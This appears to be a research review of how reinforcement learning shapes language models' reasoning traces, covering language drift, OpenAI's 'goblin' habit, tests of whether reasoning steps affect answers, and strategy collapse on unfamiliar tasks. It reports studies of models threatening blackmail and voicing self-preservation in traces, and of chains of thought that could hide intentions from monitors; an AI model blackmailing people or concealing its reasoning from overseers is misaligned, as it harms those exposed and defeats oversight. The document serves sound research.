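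This problem is realistic because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's text less varied. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes it as mode-seeking, which means it concentrates probability on some good responses rather than covering all of them. Zhang and colleagues, whose training-data detector was described earlier, found that RLVR makes a model's responses to the same prompt more alike. Drift in the sense of LD could therefore rise substantially while every trace remained clear.

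The proof of Theorem 1 would also work if the imagined model always wrote the most common human trace instead of the least likely one. The probability of all the other traces would still shrink towards zero. Sullivan and Koller's informal point, that rewarding only the answer permits gibberish in the trace, is correct. But the theorem shows what is possible, not what GRPO will do from a given base model, and Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR does not in itself cause drift.

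The limit in Theorem 2 may also be too high to matter. It depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the SFT data. If each token of some 200-token response were only 10% more probable in human language than in the SFT data, the ratio for the whole response would be 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. And if the SFT examples are in strange shorthand, a model that imitates them perfectly will write that way too.

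For Theorem 3, suppose a model writes only solutions that a person might write and that end in the right answer. Its traces are as readable as human ones and its reward is as high as possible, but its drift is infinite because it never makes the mistakes people make. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a model that writes the same correct and incorrect solutions as they do, but makes mistakes only 1% of the time, has a drift of 0.14. If it makes mistakes 0.01% of the time, its drift rises to 0.60, entirely because it is more accurate.

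Sullivan and Koller concede that the required drift can be entirely in the answers, with the traces unchanged, but maintain that this "still undeniably constitutes language drift". Their example is a problem that people usually get wrong. A model that kept the human traces but answered correctly would be giving right answers after wrong reasoning, so its traces would no longer mean what they appear to mean. That would be a problem for anyone monitoring the model, but the model could instead write the sound derivations that people rarely find, and readers could follow those.

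The theorems therefore don't show that readable reasoning must reduce reward. Experiments would have to show whether it does in practice, and Sullivan and Koller's experiments did not test Theorem 3. They cite DeepSeek's language-consistency reward as an example of such a reduction, but the reduction was small. Their guessing test doesn't measure LD either, because narrow and repetitive prose has a high LD even though a reader can easily guess where it is heading.

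### OpenAI's goblins

A developer that notices a strange habit after release is too late to plan comparison runs and has to work from whatever data it saved. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation. The habit appeared in ChatGPT's replies rather than its reasoning traces, and it came from rewarding a personality rather than correct answers, but the same methods could trace the origin of a reasoning format.

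After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

Responses with the Nerdy setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as without the setting (66.7 / 2.5 compared with 33.3 / 97.5). This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the Nerdy instructions asked for "playful use of language", which might produce some goblins in any model, and people who choose that setting may ask more questions about fantasy games. Giving the same questions to the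 model before and after the personality training, with and without the instructions, would separate these influences.

OpenAI then compared responses saved from reinforcement learning, matching those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the responses with creature words tended to get higher scores from the reward for the Nerdy personality. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but it must be at least 21, the smallest number for which a fraction can round to 76.2% (16 out of 21). If both kinds of response were equally likely to score higher in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time with 21 datasets, and less often with more.

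The creature words might have been more common in responses that were playful in other ways, and that playfulness might have earned the higher score. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the saved responses and scoring them again. But an association between the words and higher scores is enough for the habit to spread, as with language mixing.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked the mentions with and without the instructions during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, a rise from 2% to 8% of responses with the instructions would go with a rise from about 0.02% to 0.08% without them. OpenAI interprets this as transfer from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

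Transfer is a reasonable explanation, since both conditions use the same weights. However, a cause that affected all responses equally, such as mentions of goblins in shared training data, would produce the same pattern. OpenAI describes one such cause. Developers reuse some rollouts as SFT examples, so a word that reinforcement learning has made more common can enter the SFT data and become more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with unexpected mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

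GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the SFT data or the reward could explain this increase. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But this fall is weak evidence about training, because the personality had produced two thirds of the mentions and removing it would lower the total even if the model stayed the same.

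OpenAI doesn't report a run from the same checkpoint without the Nerdy reward. Four runs could separate the two routes, with and without the reward, and with the creature words either kept in the SFT data or filtered out. If mentions of goblins increased in both runs with the reward and in neither run without it, transfer within reinforcement learning would be the likely cause. If filtering alone stopped the increase outside the Nerdy setting, the reused rollouts would be the main route. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

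## Testing whether the unusual reasoning helps produce the answer

Suppose the comparison runs show that rewarding correct answers made the model write shorthand. The shorthand may be useful, for example because shorter steps let the model make more attempts within the token limit. It may be harmless and have spread only because it happened to occur in successful rollouts early in the run. It may also be a by-product of something useful, such as re-checking sums, which the model happens to do in abbreviations. In that case, deleting the shorthand would lower accuracy because it would also remove the checks, but rewriting it in full sentences would not.

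### Behaviours that accompany correct answers

The cheapest evidence is a correlation between a behaviour and correct answers. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled each trace for nine behaviours, and the team calculated the "lift" of each one:

lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

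They compared models trained to reason at length with instruction-tuned models from the same families. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' traces and 3% to 15% of the others. Hypothesis testing and expressions of uncertainty also became much more common, but confidence calibration, meaning that the stated certainty fits the strength of the reasoning, did not. These are the lifts in percentage points for language models without image input:

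| Behaviour | All models and questions | Same question, Qwen3-4B reasoning model | Same question, Qwen3-4B instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training doesn't favour the behaviours most closely linked to correct answers. The same-question columns, based on eight traces for each of 250 maths problems, make this less clear. Models express doubt and correct themselves more on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often, so the pooled figures make both behaviours look worse than they are. In the reasoning model, self-correction's same-question lift is almost as high as confidence calibration's.

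The lift for confidence calibration is also suspiciously large. GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled the traces, so it may have marked confident traces as overconfident because their answers were wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues note that the calibration label is rare among lucky guesses (3.4%), which suggests that it partly follows the quality of the reasoning. But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, so the two judgments are not independent.

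Even on a single question, an attempt may produce calmer prose because it is already going well, so the correlation doesn't show that the prose affects the answer. To find out whether a behaviour contributes to the answer, researchers have to change the behaviour and check whether the answer changes.

### Changing a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each step in a trace affects the answer:

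1. Record the answer that the model gives after its full trace.
2. Cut the trace after the step under test, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability of that answer.
3. Slightly change the numbers in the step and measure the probability again.
4. Repeat both measurements with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too.

The "true-thinking score" is the average size of the two effects:

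TTS = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose the model has calculated a result and then checks it. Altering the check lowers the probability of the answer only from 98% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact, but from 60% to 10% when they are altered too. The model can therefore use the check, although it doesn't need it when the earlier steps are intact. The score averages the two drops, giving ½ × (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255.

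Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. The range of 30% to 60% in the Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* comes from these figures.

The test probably underestimates steps such as "try working backwards from 32", which contribute through what the model writes next, because the model has to answer immediately. The test also changes only the numbers, not the wording, so a low score for a step in shorthand doesn't show that the shorthand was useless. Testing the format would require keeping the numbers and rewriting the step as a full sentence.

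Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, which preserved most of its accuracy. However, they chose which steps to delete after the model had finished, and it may have needed to write those steps to find the others. They got better evidence by fine-tuning Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with half the steps removed. The fine-tuned model used an average of 488 tokens on MATH instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper reports a 66% reduction in tokens, but the drop from 732 to 488 is 33%.) At least some of the omitted text was therefore unnecessary for this model.

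Text can also help a model even when its meaning doesn't matter. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. At Arizona State University, replacing correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. If a strange format lengthens the traces, meaningless text of the same length is a useful control. The researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that results from small open models may not hold for the newest commercial ones. This limitation applies less to Zhao and colleagues, whose largest model has 1.1 trillion parameters.

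### Why an edited trace can mislead

A trace with a sentence deleted or inserted is unfamiliar input for the model. Accuracy may fall because the text is no longer coherent, or stay the same because the model ignores the edit. Jose's test, which keeps only the legible text, also removes any sound reasoning after the point where the trace is cut, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that the illegible text itself helped.

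In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared sentences inserted into a model's reasoning trace with sentences the model produced itself at the same point. They used scenarios in which a model may threaten to expose someone's private information, and tried to discourage this by inserting a sentence of doubt or an ethical objection. Some of the inserted sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. To get the model's own sentences, they sampled many continuations from that point and chose sentences with the intended meaning.

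The sentences from elsewhere hardly changed the final decision, whereas the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the threats. In the blackmail scenario, 25% to 28% of the sentences from elsewhere had no visible effect even on the text around them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. A researcher who had used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that the trace has little influence on the decision. However, the resampled sentences may also have differed in content, since a doubt generated at that point in the trace may be more specific than a general one written in advance.

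When a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole trace, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and made almost no difference to the decision. Sentences that laid out a plan were harder to remove and affected the decision more. A test that asks for the answer immediately, as Zhao and colleagues' does, could easily miss the effect of a plan.

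To test the shorthand, a researcher could stop each trace where the abbreviations begin, sample 100 continuations, and compare how often the shorthand and full-sentence continuations reach the correct answer. Both kinds would be text the model produces naturally, but they might contain different calculations. The researcher should therefore also rewrite some of the shorthand continuations in full sentences and let the model finish from there.

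### How Kim and colleagues measured dialogue

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning models do better partly because their reasoning takes an unusual form, a simulated debate between different perspectives.

They gave six models 8,262 problems covering logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each trace: asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. It also counted 12 social roles, such as agreeing or asking for an opinion, from a scheme that the sociologist Robert Bales devised for human groups. The judge's agreement with a human rater on the four behaviours ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

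This table shows how many percentage points more often each behaviour occurred at least twice in a reasoning model's trace than in that of its instruction-tuned counterpart, after adjustment for the problem and the length of the trace:

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
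| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (p = 0.13) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The differences are large, except in R1 for conflict, the behaviour closest to a debate. But the definitions are very broad. "Let's try X…? This gives us Y" counts as a question and answer, a change of approach counts as a shift of perspective, and "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict. A single voice working by trial and error would meet all three definitions. In one published trace, the model tries four combinations of numbers and notes each time that the result is wrong. The judge counted four questions with answers, four shifts of perspective and four conflicts, as well as four instances of verification, which the study treats as a separate behaviour.

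Kim and colleagues also had the judge count the distinct perspectives in a trace. They validated this on 1,196 human debates, where the judge's count correlated closely with the true number of speakers (0.86). Every debate had at least two speakers, so the validation doesn't show how often the judge finds several perspectives in a text by one author. The judge's instructions listed words such as "wait" and "however", and a move from calculation to checking, as possible signs of a new perspective.

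Dialogue was more common on harder problems, which is consistent with it helping to solve them, but also with it being only a by-product of repeated failed attempts.

### Steering one feature

To test for a causal effect, Kim and colleagues changed the model's activations while it was writing. They used a sparse autoencoder on one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. From 32,768 features they chose number 30939, which responds to words such as "Oh!" that mark surprise in a conversation. At each token, they added a multiple of this feature's direction d to the activations h:

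h′ = h + s × d

The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 problems, accuracy was 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at s = +10 and 23.8% at s = −10. All four conversational behaviours became more frequent with positive steering and less frequent with negative steering.

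The result is good evidence that this intervention improves the model's performance on Countdown, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue. Steering at +10 also added almost six verifications per trace. In the published example, the trace without steering is one short paragraph that breaks the rules of the game. The steered trace is very long, and in it the model tries one combination after another until it finds the answer. The extra attempts alone could explain the higher accuracy, which Kim and colleagues don't adjust for trace length. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points.

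Kim and colleagues also steered 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, each on 16 problems. Accuracy averaged 4.2 points higher with the conversational features. However, the researchers chose only conversational features that tend to respond near the start of a sentence, and did not apply this filter to the non-conversational ones. Steering at the start of a sentence may be more likely to change the course of the model's reasoning, whatever the feature represents. A fairer control would use non-conversational features that respond at the same position.

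Steering can go wrong in the same way as editing, because a large enough push produces activations that the model never has on its own. Accuracy fell at strengths of +15 and −15, and the team left these settings out of the analysis. A fall in accuracy may mean that the intervention damaged the model in general, so a rise, as at +10, is easier to interpret.

### Training on dialogue or monologue

Kim and colleagues then trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown for 250 steps, using PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%. There was no reward for dialogue. Every ten steps, they tested the model on 1,024 held-out Countdown problems. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions with answers became more frequent first, then conflicts and shifts of perspective, but the shifts became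 less frequent again after about step 160. Reconciliation hardly increased.

Dialogue can therefore spread without a direct reward, at least as this judge defines it. To find out whether it helps, the team gave two further copies of the model SFT before the same reinforcement learning. One copy learned from 500 dialogues between two to four invented characters, and the other from monologues on the same problems. All the examples reached the correct answer. The team repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B:

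| Model and reinforcement learning step | No SFT | SFT on monologue | SFT on dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, step 40 | about 6% | 28% | about 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | – | 5% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | – | about 18% | 40% |

The paper states all of these figures in its text except the 6%, which is read from its graph. With 1,024 test problems, a gap of 10 points is too large to come from the choice of problems. But the paper doesn't report how much results vary across training seeds, and accuracy was rising so steeply at step 40 that a short delay in one run could produce the same gap.

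The results for the two models also agree less well than the paper suggests. In Qwen, the dialogue-tuned model improved faster, but the monologue-tuned model and the one without SFT eventually caught up. In Llama, the dialogue-tuned model's lead was still growing at step 150. The main text says that dialogue-tuned models reach a higher final accuracy, but the caption of the learning curves says that the dialogue and monologue models eventually converge. The training examples also differed. Qwen's dialogues had a separate tag for each speaker, whereas for Llama the team merged the speakers' reasoning into one block to make the lengths more comparable.

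The improvement that Kim and colleagues attribute to the conversational structure itself may instead come from the mistakes and corrections in the dialogues. In the sample dialogue, one character reaches 20, another objects that the target is 32, and they try again. The monologue for the same problem goes straight to the solution and checks it. If this is typical, only the dialogues taught the model to notice a failed attempt and recover. The instructions for writing the dialogues even included a note that disagreement can help. Rewriting each dialogue in a single voice, with every mistake and correction kept, would separate the effect of the format from that of the content.

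*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* makes a more cautious claim in the abstract of its ICML 2026 version, which claims faster improvement only over base models and leaves out the comparison with monologue.

### Which of these tests were out of distribution

The 1,024 Countdown problems were held out but not out of distribution, since they were the same kind of puzzle as the training problems. The 8,262 problems were much more varied, but nobody outside the companies that trained R1 and QwQ knows how they differ from those models' training data. Steering changed the model's activations rather than the prompts, so it did not test the model on unfamiliar problems either.

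The misinformation experiment comes closest to testing how well models handle a task they have never practised. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on Countdown dialogues, then trained them with reinforcement learning to classify 23,299 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact as true, half true or false. These models improved faster at first than models that had not been fine-tuned on the dialogues. The dialogues did not cover fact-checking, but the models trained on PolitiFact claims before and during the test, so the experiment measured how much the dialogues sped up early learning of a new task.

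It also had no monologue condition. SFT on any worked examples might have given the same head start, for instance by teaching the model to finish its reasoning and put its answer in the right place. A direct test would be to give PolitiFact claims to the models trained only on Countdown, without further training, and measure both accuracy and the amount of dialogue.

### Asking for a different format

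The most obvious test is to ask the model to reason in plain sentences and see whether its accuracy falls. This works only if the model follows the instruction. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, introduces CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measures how often models follow instructions about how to write their chains of thought. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark of science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with one rule for the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence.

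OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models. The share of traces that followed the rule ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, and the models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat more often, and longer reasoning lowered compliance. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that increase compliance, but the improvement carried over poorly to new kinds of rules.

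OpenAI sees the low scores as good news, because a model that can't control the form of its reasoning may also be unable to hide its intentions from a monitor. It acknowledges that obeying a user's rule is only a proxy for hiding intentions, and that it doesn't yet know why the scores are so low.

Reinforcement learning appears to reduce this control. Compliance fell more than tenfold during the training of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model trained on mathematics. The model may have lost some of its ability to follow instructions, since a reward for correct maths answers doesn't reinforce following rules about style. But longer traces could also have contributed, as with counts of language switches. If each sentence has a 99% chance of following the rule, a trace of 50 sentences has a 61% chance of following it throughout, while a trace of 300 sentences has only a 5% chance, a twelvefold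 fall. Either reporting compliance per sentence or testing the same rules on the final answers at each checkpoint would separate the two explanations.

Such low compliance makes the simple test hard to interpret. Suppose the shorthand model is told to write full sentences and its accuracy doesn't change. If it obeyed in only 10% of its traces, a loss of 10 points in those traces would lower the average by only 1 point. Restricting the analysis to traces where the model obeyed would introduce a bias, because those tend to be short traces on easy questions. If accuracy does fall, the cause may be the effort of following any rule. The researcher can check this by giving the model a similarly difficult rule that still allows the shorthand, such as starting every line with a number.

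Researchers can also force a format, as Li and colleagues did when they blocked English tokens, but then the model has to continue from words it would not have generated on its own. A better test of shorthand would probably be to rewrite several hundred of the model's own traces in full sentences, keeping every calculation and mistake. Researchers would then fine-tune one copy of the model on the rewritten traces and another on the originals. If both copies solve equally many new problems when given enough tokens to finish, the model doesn't need the shorthand. If the copy trained on full sentences does worse only under the original token limit, the shorthand was useful for saving tokens.

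## Comparing accuracy and reasoning strategy on unfamiliar tasks

A model may do worse on an unfamiliar task because it has stopped using the method it learned, or because it still uses the method but makes mistakes. Accuracy alone can't separate these cases. Researchers therefore need to score each response twice, once for its answer and once for its reasoning strategy, the method it follows to reach the answer. Four outcomes are possible under a shift:

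| | Answers still correct | Answers now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Method persists** | The skill carries over, or the old method happens to work on the new task | The model makes slips, runs out of tokens, or uses a method that doesn't suit the new task |
| **Method changes** | The replacement is good enough, such as trying every possibility when there are few | The replacement fails |

The researcher has to record whether each response is correct and whether it uses the learned method, because separate totals don't show how the two are related. If half of a model's responses use the method and half are correct, all of the correct responses may use it, or none may.

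### Recovering the inputs of string functions

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, designed a task that makes a model's method fairly easy to recognise. The prompt contains the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model sees a target output and must find several different inputs that produce it.

In one of Pang and Wang's problems, a function takes a ten-digit input, replaces the first digit with the sum of the first and last digits, and drops the last digit. It then replaces every digit with its remainder after division by 5. The model has to find three inputs that produce 424331344. It can work backwards by copying the last eight digits of the target into the middle of the input, then choosing a first and a last digit whose sum leaves a remainder of 4. This gives 4243313440, 3243313441 and 2243313442. Pang and Wang call this derivation.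 The alternative, enumeration, is to guess all ten digits at once and check the result. Only 5,120 of the ten billion possible inputs work, so a random guess succeeds about once in 2 million attempts.

Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 50,000 tasks built from 18 functions and kept six other functions for testing. The training targets had 4 to 6 digits, and each task asked for two inputs. The familiar test set kept these settings and changed only the functions. Four OOD sets of 1,024 tasks each went further:

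| Test set | Change from the familiar tasks |
|---|---|
| More Answers | 3 to 6 inputs instead of two |
| Longer Outputs | Targets of 6 to 10 digits |
| Longer Outputs and More Answers | Both of these changes |
| Length Change | Functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input |

The last set changes more than its name suggests. All its functions use remainders after division by 5, and the problem above has a nine-digit target and asks for three inputs. A failure on this set therefore can't be attributed to the change in length alone.

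If a task asks for k inputs and the model submits m, of which c are correct and different from each other, the score is

score = min(c, k) / max(k, m)

If a model has to find three inputs and submits four, two of them correct, it scores 2/4 = 0.5. Submitting only the two correct ones would have scored 2/3, so padding the list with guesses lowers the score. The reported accuracy is the average of these partial scores.

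### From derivation to enumeration

After training, the model scored about 91% on the familiar set and derived its answers in 85% of cases. Its accuracy stayed above 80% on More Answers. On the three harder sets, it derived its answers in fewer than half of cases, and on Length Change its accuracy fell to 6%. Pang and Wang call this reasoning-strategy collapse. They argue that the base model can't have been too weak, since after training it solved the familiar tasks, and that training hadn't taught it to cheat, since it solved them by a sound method.

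An LLM judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, assigned the labels to both correct and incorrect responses. It agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 randomly chosen traces. Errors at that rate can't explain the drop from 85% to 48% on Length Change unless the judge is much less accurate on that set. Pang and Wang don't report agreement for each set.

The definition of the labels is a bigger concern. The judge had a third label, "loop", for responses that spend most of their tokens repeating the same attempts, and Pang and Wang counted loops as enumeration. But under the judge's instructions, a loop can begin with a valid derivation. A derivation that gets stuck therefore counts as enumeration, so the share of derivations falls partly because responses fail. This makes the two scores less independent than they look. Separate figures for the three labels would show how much this matters.

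In most of the failures, the model kept trying digits in a loop until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. A higher limit would help little if the model was really enumerating possible answers. If it needs 50 tokens to check a guess, it can make about 160 guesses within the limit and 330 within twice the limit, but each guess may have only a one in 2 million chance of being right. A higher limit could help the model finish derivations that were merely long, but Pang and Wang don't report how many of those there were. Their decoding method may also have contributed, because they tested with greedy decoding, which tends to produce more repetition than the random sampling they used in training. Repeating the test with sampling and a doubled limit would be an easy way to check both possibilities.

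### Adding problems with a single answer

Pang and Wang trained a second model on an equal mixture of the original tasks and tasks with only one answer. In one of the new tasks, for example, the function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. These tasks are less like the test problems, which ask for several answers. Accuracy on the familiar set hardly changed, but the results on Length Change did:

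| Run | Accuracy, original tasks | Accuracy, mixture | Derivation, original tasks | Derivation, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| Second | 5.7% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 95.1% |
| Third | 4.1% | 18.3% | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The likely reason is that guessing works more often when a problem has many answers. Suppose a function replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, comparing the last digit with the first. For the target 22, 16 of the 100 two-digit inputs work, so about one guess in six earns a reward, compared with one in 100 if only one input worked. The original tasks therefore sometimes reward enumeration, while in the single-answer tasks a model can earn a reward almost only by deriving the answer.

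Pang and Wang also tested other explanations. The mixture helped again with a different family of functions. Adding more functions with many answers, so that both models trained on the same number of functions, did not help. The mixture was not consistently harder either, since the training reward of the model trained on it caught up with the original model's and then passed it.

On Length Change, the second model used the right method, derivation, in 91.6% of cases but scored only 25.2%. The change of method can explain only part of its improvement. The original model derived in 48.0% of cases and scored 6.0%, so its derivations were correct at most 12.5% of the time. Deriving in 91.6% of cases at that rate would give an accuracy of about 11.5%, less than half of what the second model achieved. Unless the tasks that the original model enumerated were much easier to derive, the mixture must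 also have taught the second model to carry out derivations better.

More single-answer problems did not always improve accuracy. A model trained on three of them for every original task derived most often, but the model trained on an equal mixture was more accurate. Pang and Wang read the responses to 128 OOD tasks on which the models' results differed. The model trained on more single-answer problems made errors carrying out the method on 32.8% of these tasks, compared with 24.2% for the equal-mixture model. It gave too few answers on 11.7%, presumably because it had less practice at finding several.

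The evidence for transfer to mathematics is weak. The model trained on the equal mixture averaged 39.8% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 35.9% for the original model, but seven problems in the three smallest benchmarks account for 87% of the difference.

### How a reward for answers can favour a method

Pang and Wang's theory explains how GRPO can favour one method over another even though it gives every token in a response the same advantage. Let p(s) be the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from its current point s in the response. In their idealised setting, where an answer is either right or wrong, the advantage of the next token is the change it makes to that probability:

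A_t = p(s_{t+1}) − p(s_t)

Suppose a model solves a problem in 25% of attempts, but in 60% of those where it has written an equation that fixes most of the digits. Writing the equation then raises the probability of success by 0.35. Rejecting one guess out of millions barely changes it.

GRPO doesn't measure these changes. However, Pang and Wang prove that with very large groups, its average update points in the same direction as it would if GRPO measured them, because the credit useless tokens receive in successful responses cancels the blame they receive in failed ones. Much noise remains in groups of 16, the size they used.

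They also measure how much a problem requires the model to narrow down its options:

D = log(number of possible inputs / number of correct inputs)

For the ten-digit problem above, D is about 20.9 bits. If each step can supply at most log b bits, a response with T steps needs T log b ≥ D. Fewer steps or fewer correct inputs should therefore favour methods that rule out many inputs at once. Pang and Wang tested this by lowering the token limit in training to 5,000 and, separately, forbidding certain digits in certain positions. Both changes increased the share of derivations, but neither gave the best overall accuracy.

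The theory is about the training problems, where the original model already derived its answers most of the time. It doesn't predict what a model will do when a problem looks unfamiliar. The study also covers only one base model. Pang and Wang judged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct too weak for the experiment because it reached only 27.1% on the familiar tasks after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct too strong because it reached 97.8% after 20 steps.

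### Carrying gains to other subjects

Researchers can make string-function tasks harder in controlled ways, but users also want to know whether training on mathematics helps a model with medicine or law. Most studies of this question measure only accuracy.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 released models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", such as medical, legal and financial questions. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the areas each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other areas.

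A few models strongly influence these averages. The mean difference between the two changes is 6.1 points, but the median is only about 2.5. Eight of the 18 models became worse even in their own area. Released models also differ in their algorithms, data and base models, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from R1's traces. They trained each copy with GRPO on 40,000 problems from one area. Training on mathematics improved accuracy in both mathematics and programming, but training on either subject lowered accuracy on knowledge-intensive questions. No copy improved significantly over all the tasks outside its own area.

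Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between areas with similar patterns of reasoning. After training on knowledge-intensive questions, however, the third copy did worse on the benchmarks for that area and better on mathematics, which doesn't fit this account well. The team suggests that such questions involve a wider range of reasoning, including the kind used in mathematics. A simpler possibility is that almost any further reinforcement learning would have helped this base model finish its maths answers, which a run with random rewards could test. Training on mathematics also doesn't always lower accuracy in other areas. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere.

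### Agents that reason before they act

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied agents, which take a series of actions in an environment. One experiment trained a model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and tested it on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model either wrote out its reasoning before each action or acted directly:

| | WebShop success |
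|---|---|
| Before training on ALFWorld | 38.3% |
| After training with explicit reasoning | 30.5% |
| After training without explicit reasoning | 1.0% |

These are averages over several checkpoints and three seeds. The model's success on ALFWorld was little help in predicting the difference, since it rose by 60.6 points with reasoning and 51.3 points without. When the team started from another checkpoint, the version without reasoning did slightly better on ALFWorld (77% against 73%), but its success on WebShop fell to 0.8%, compared with 15.2% for the version with reasoning.

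Training on ALFWorld lowered WebShop success in every case, so explicit reasoning preserved an existing skill rather than producing a new one. WebShop was also not entirely unfamiliar, because the earlier supervised fine-tuning had included WebShop episodes. Liu and colleagues turned reasoning off in both training and testing, but they don't report how well the untrained model did on WebShop without reasoning. If it also scored near 1%, training without reasoning did little harm. Testing both trained models with and without reasoning would separate the effect of reasoning during training from its effect during testing. However, in several comparisons where the unfamiliar task was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the models without reasoning did better.

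### The dispute over imitation and reinforcement learning

In 2025, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. Models trained with RL could apply what they had learned when the rules changed, while models trained with SFT tended to keep following the training rules. The title became a common summary of the difference between the methods.

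Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for the same difference in more realistic tasks. For each group of benchmarks g, they averaged the relative gains over the base model and divided the result by the corresponding average for mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math, where ΔR is the average of (new score − base score) / base score

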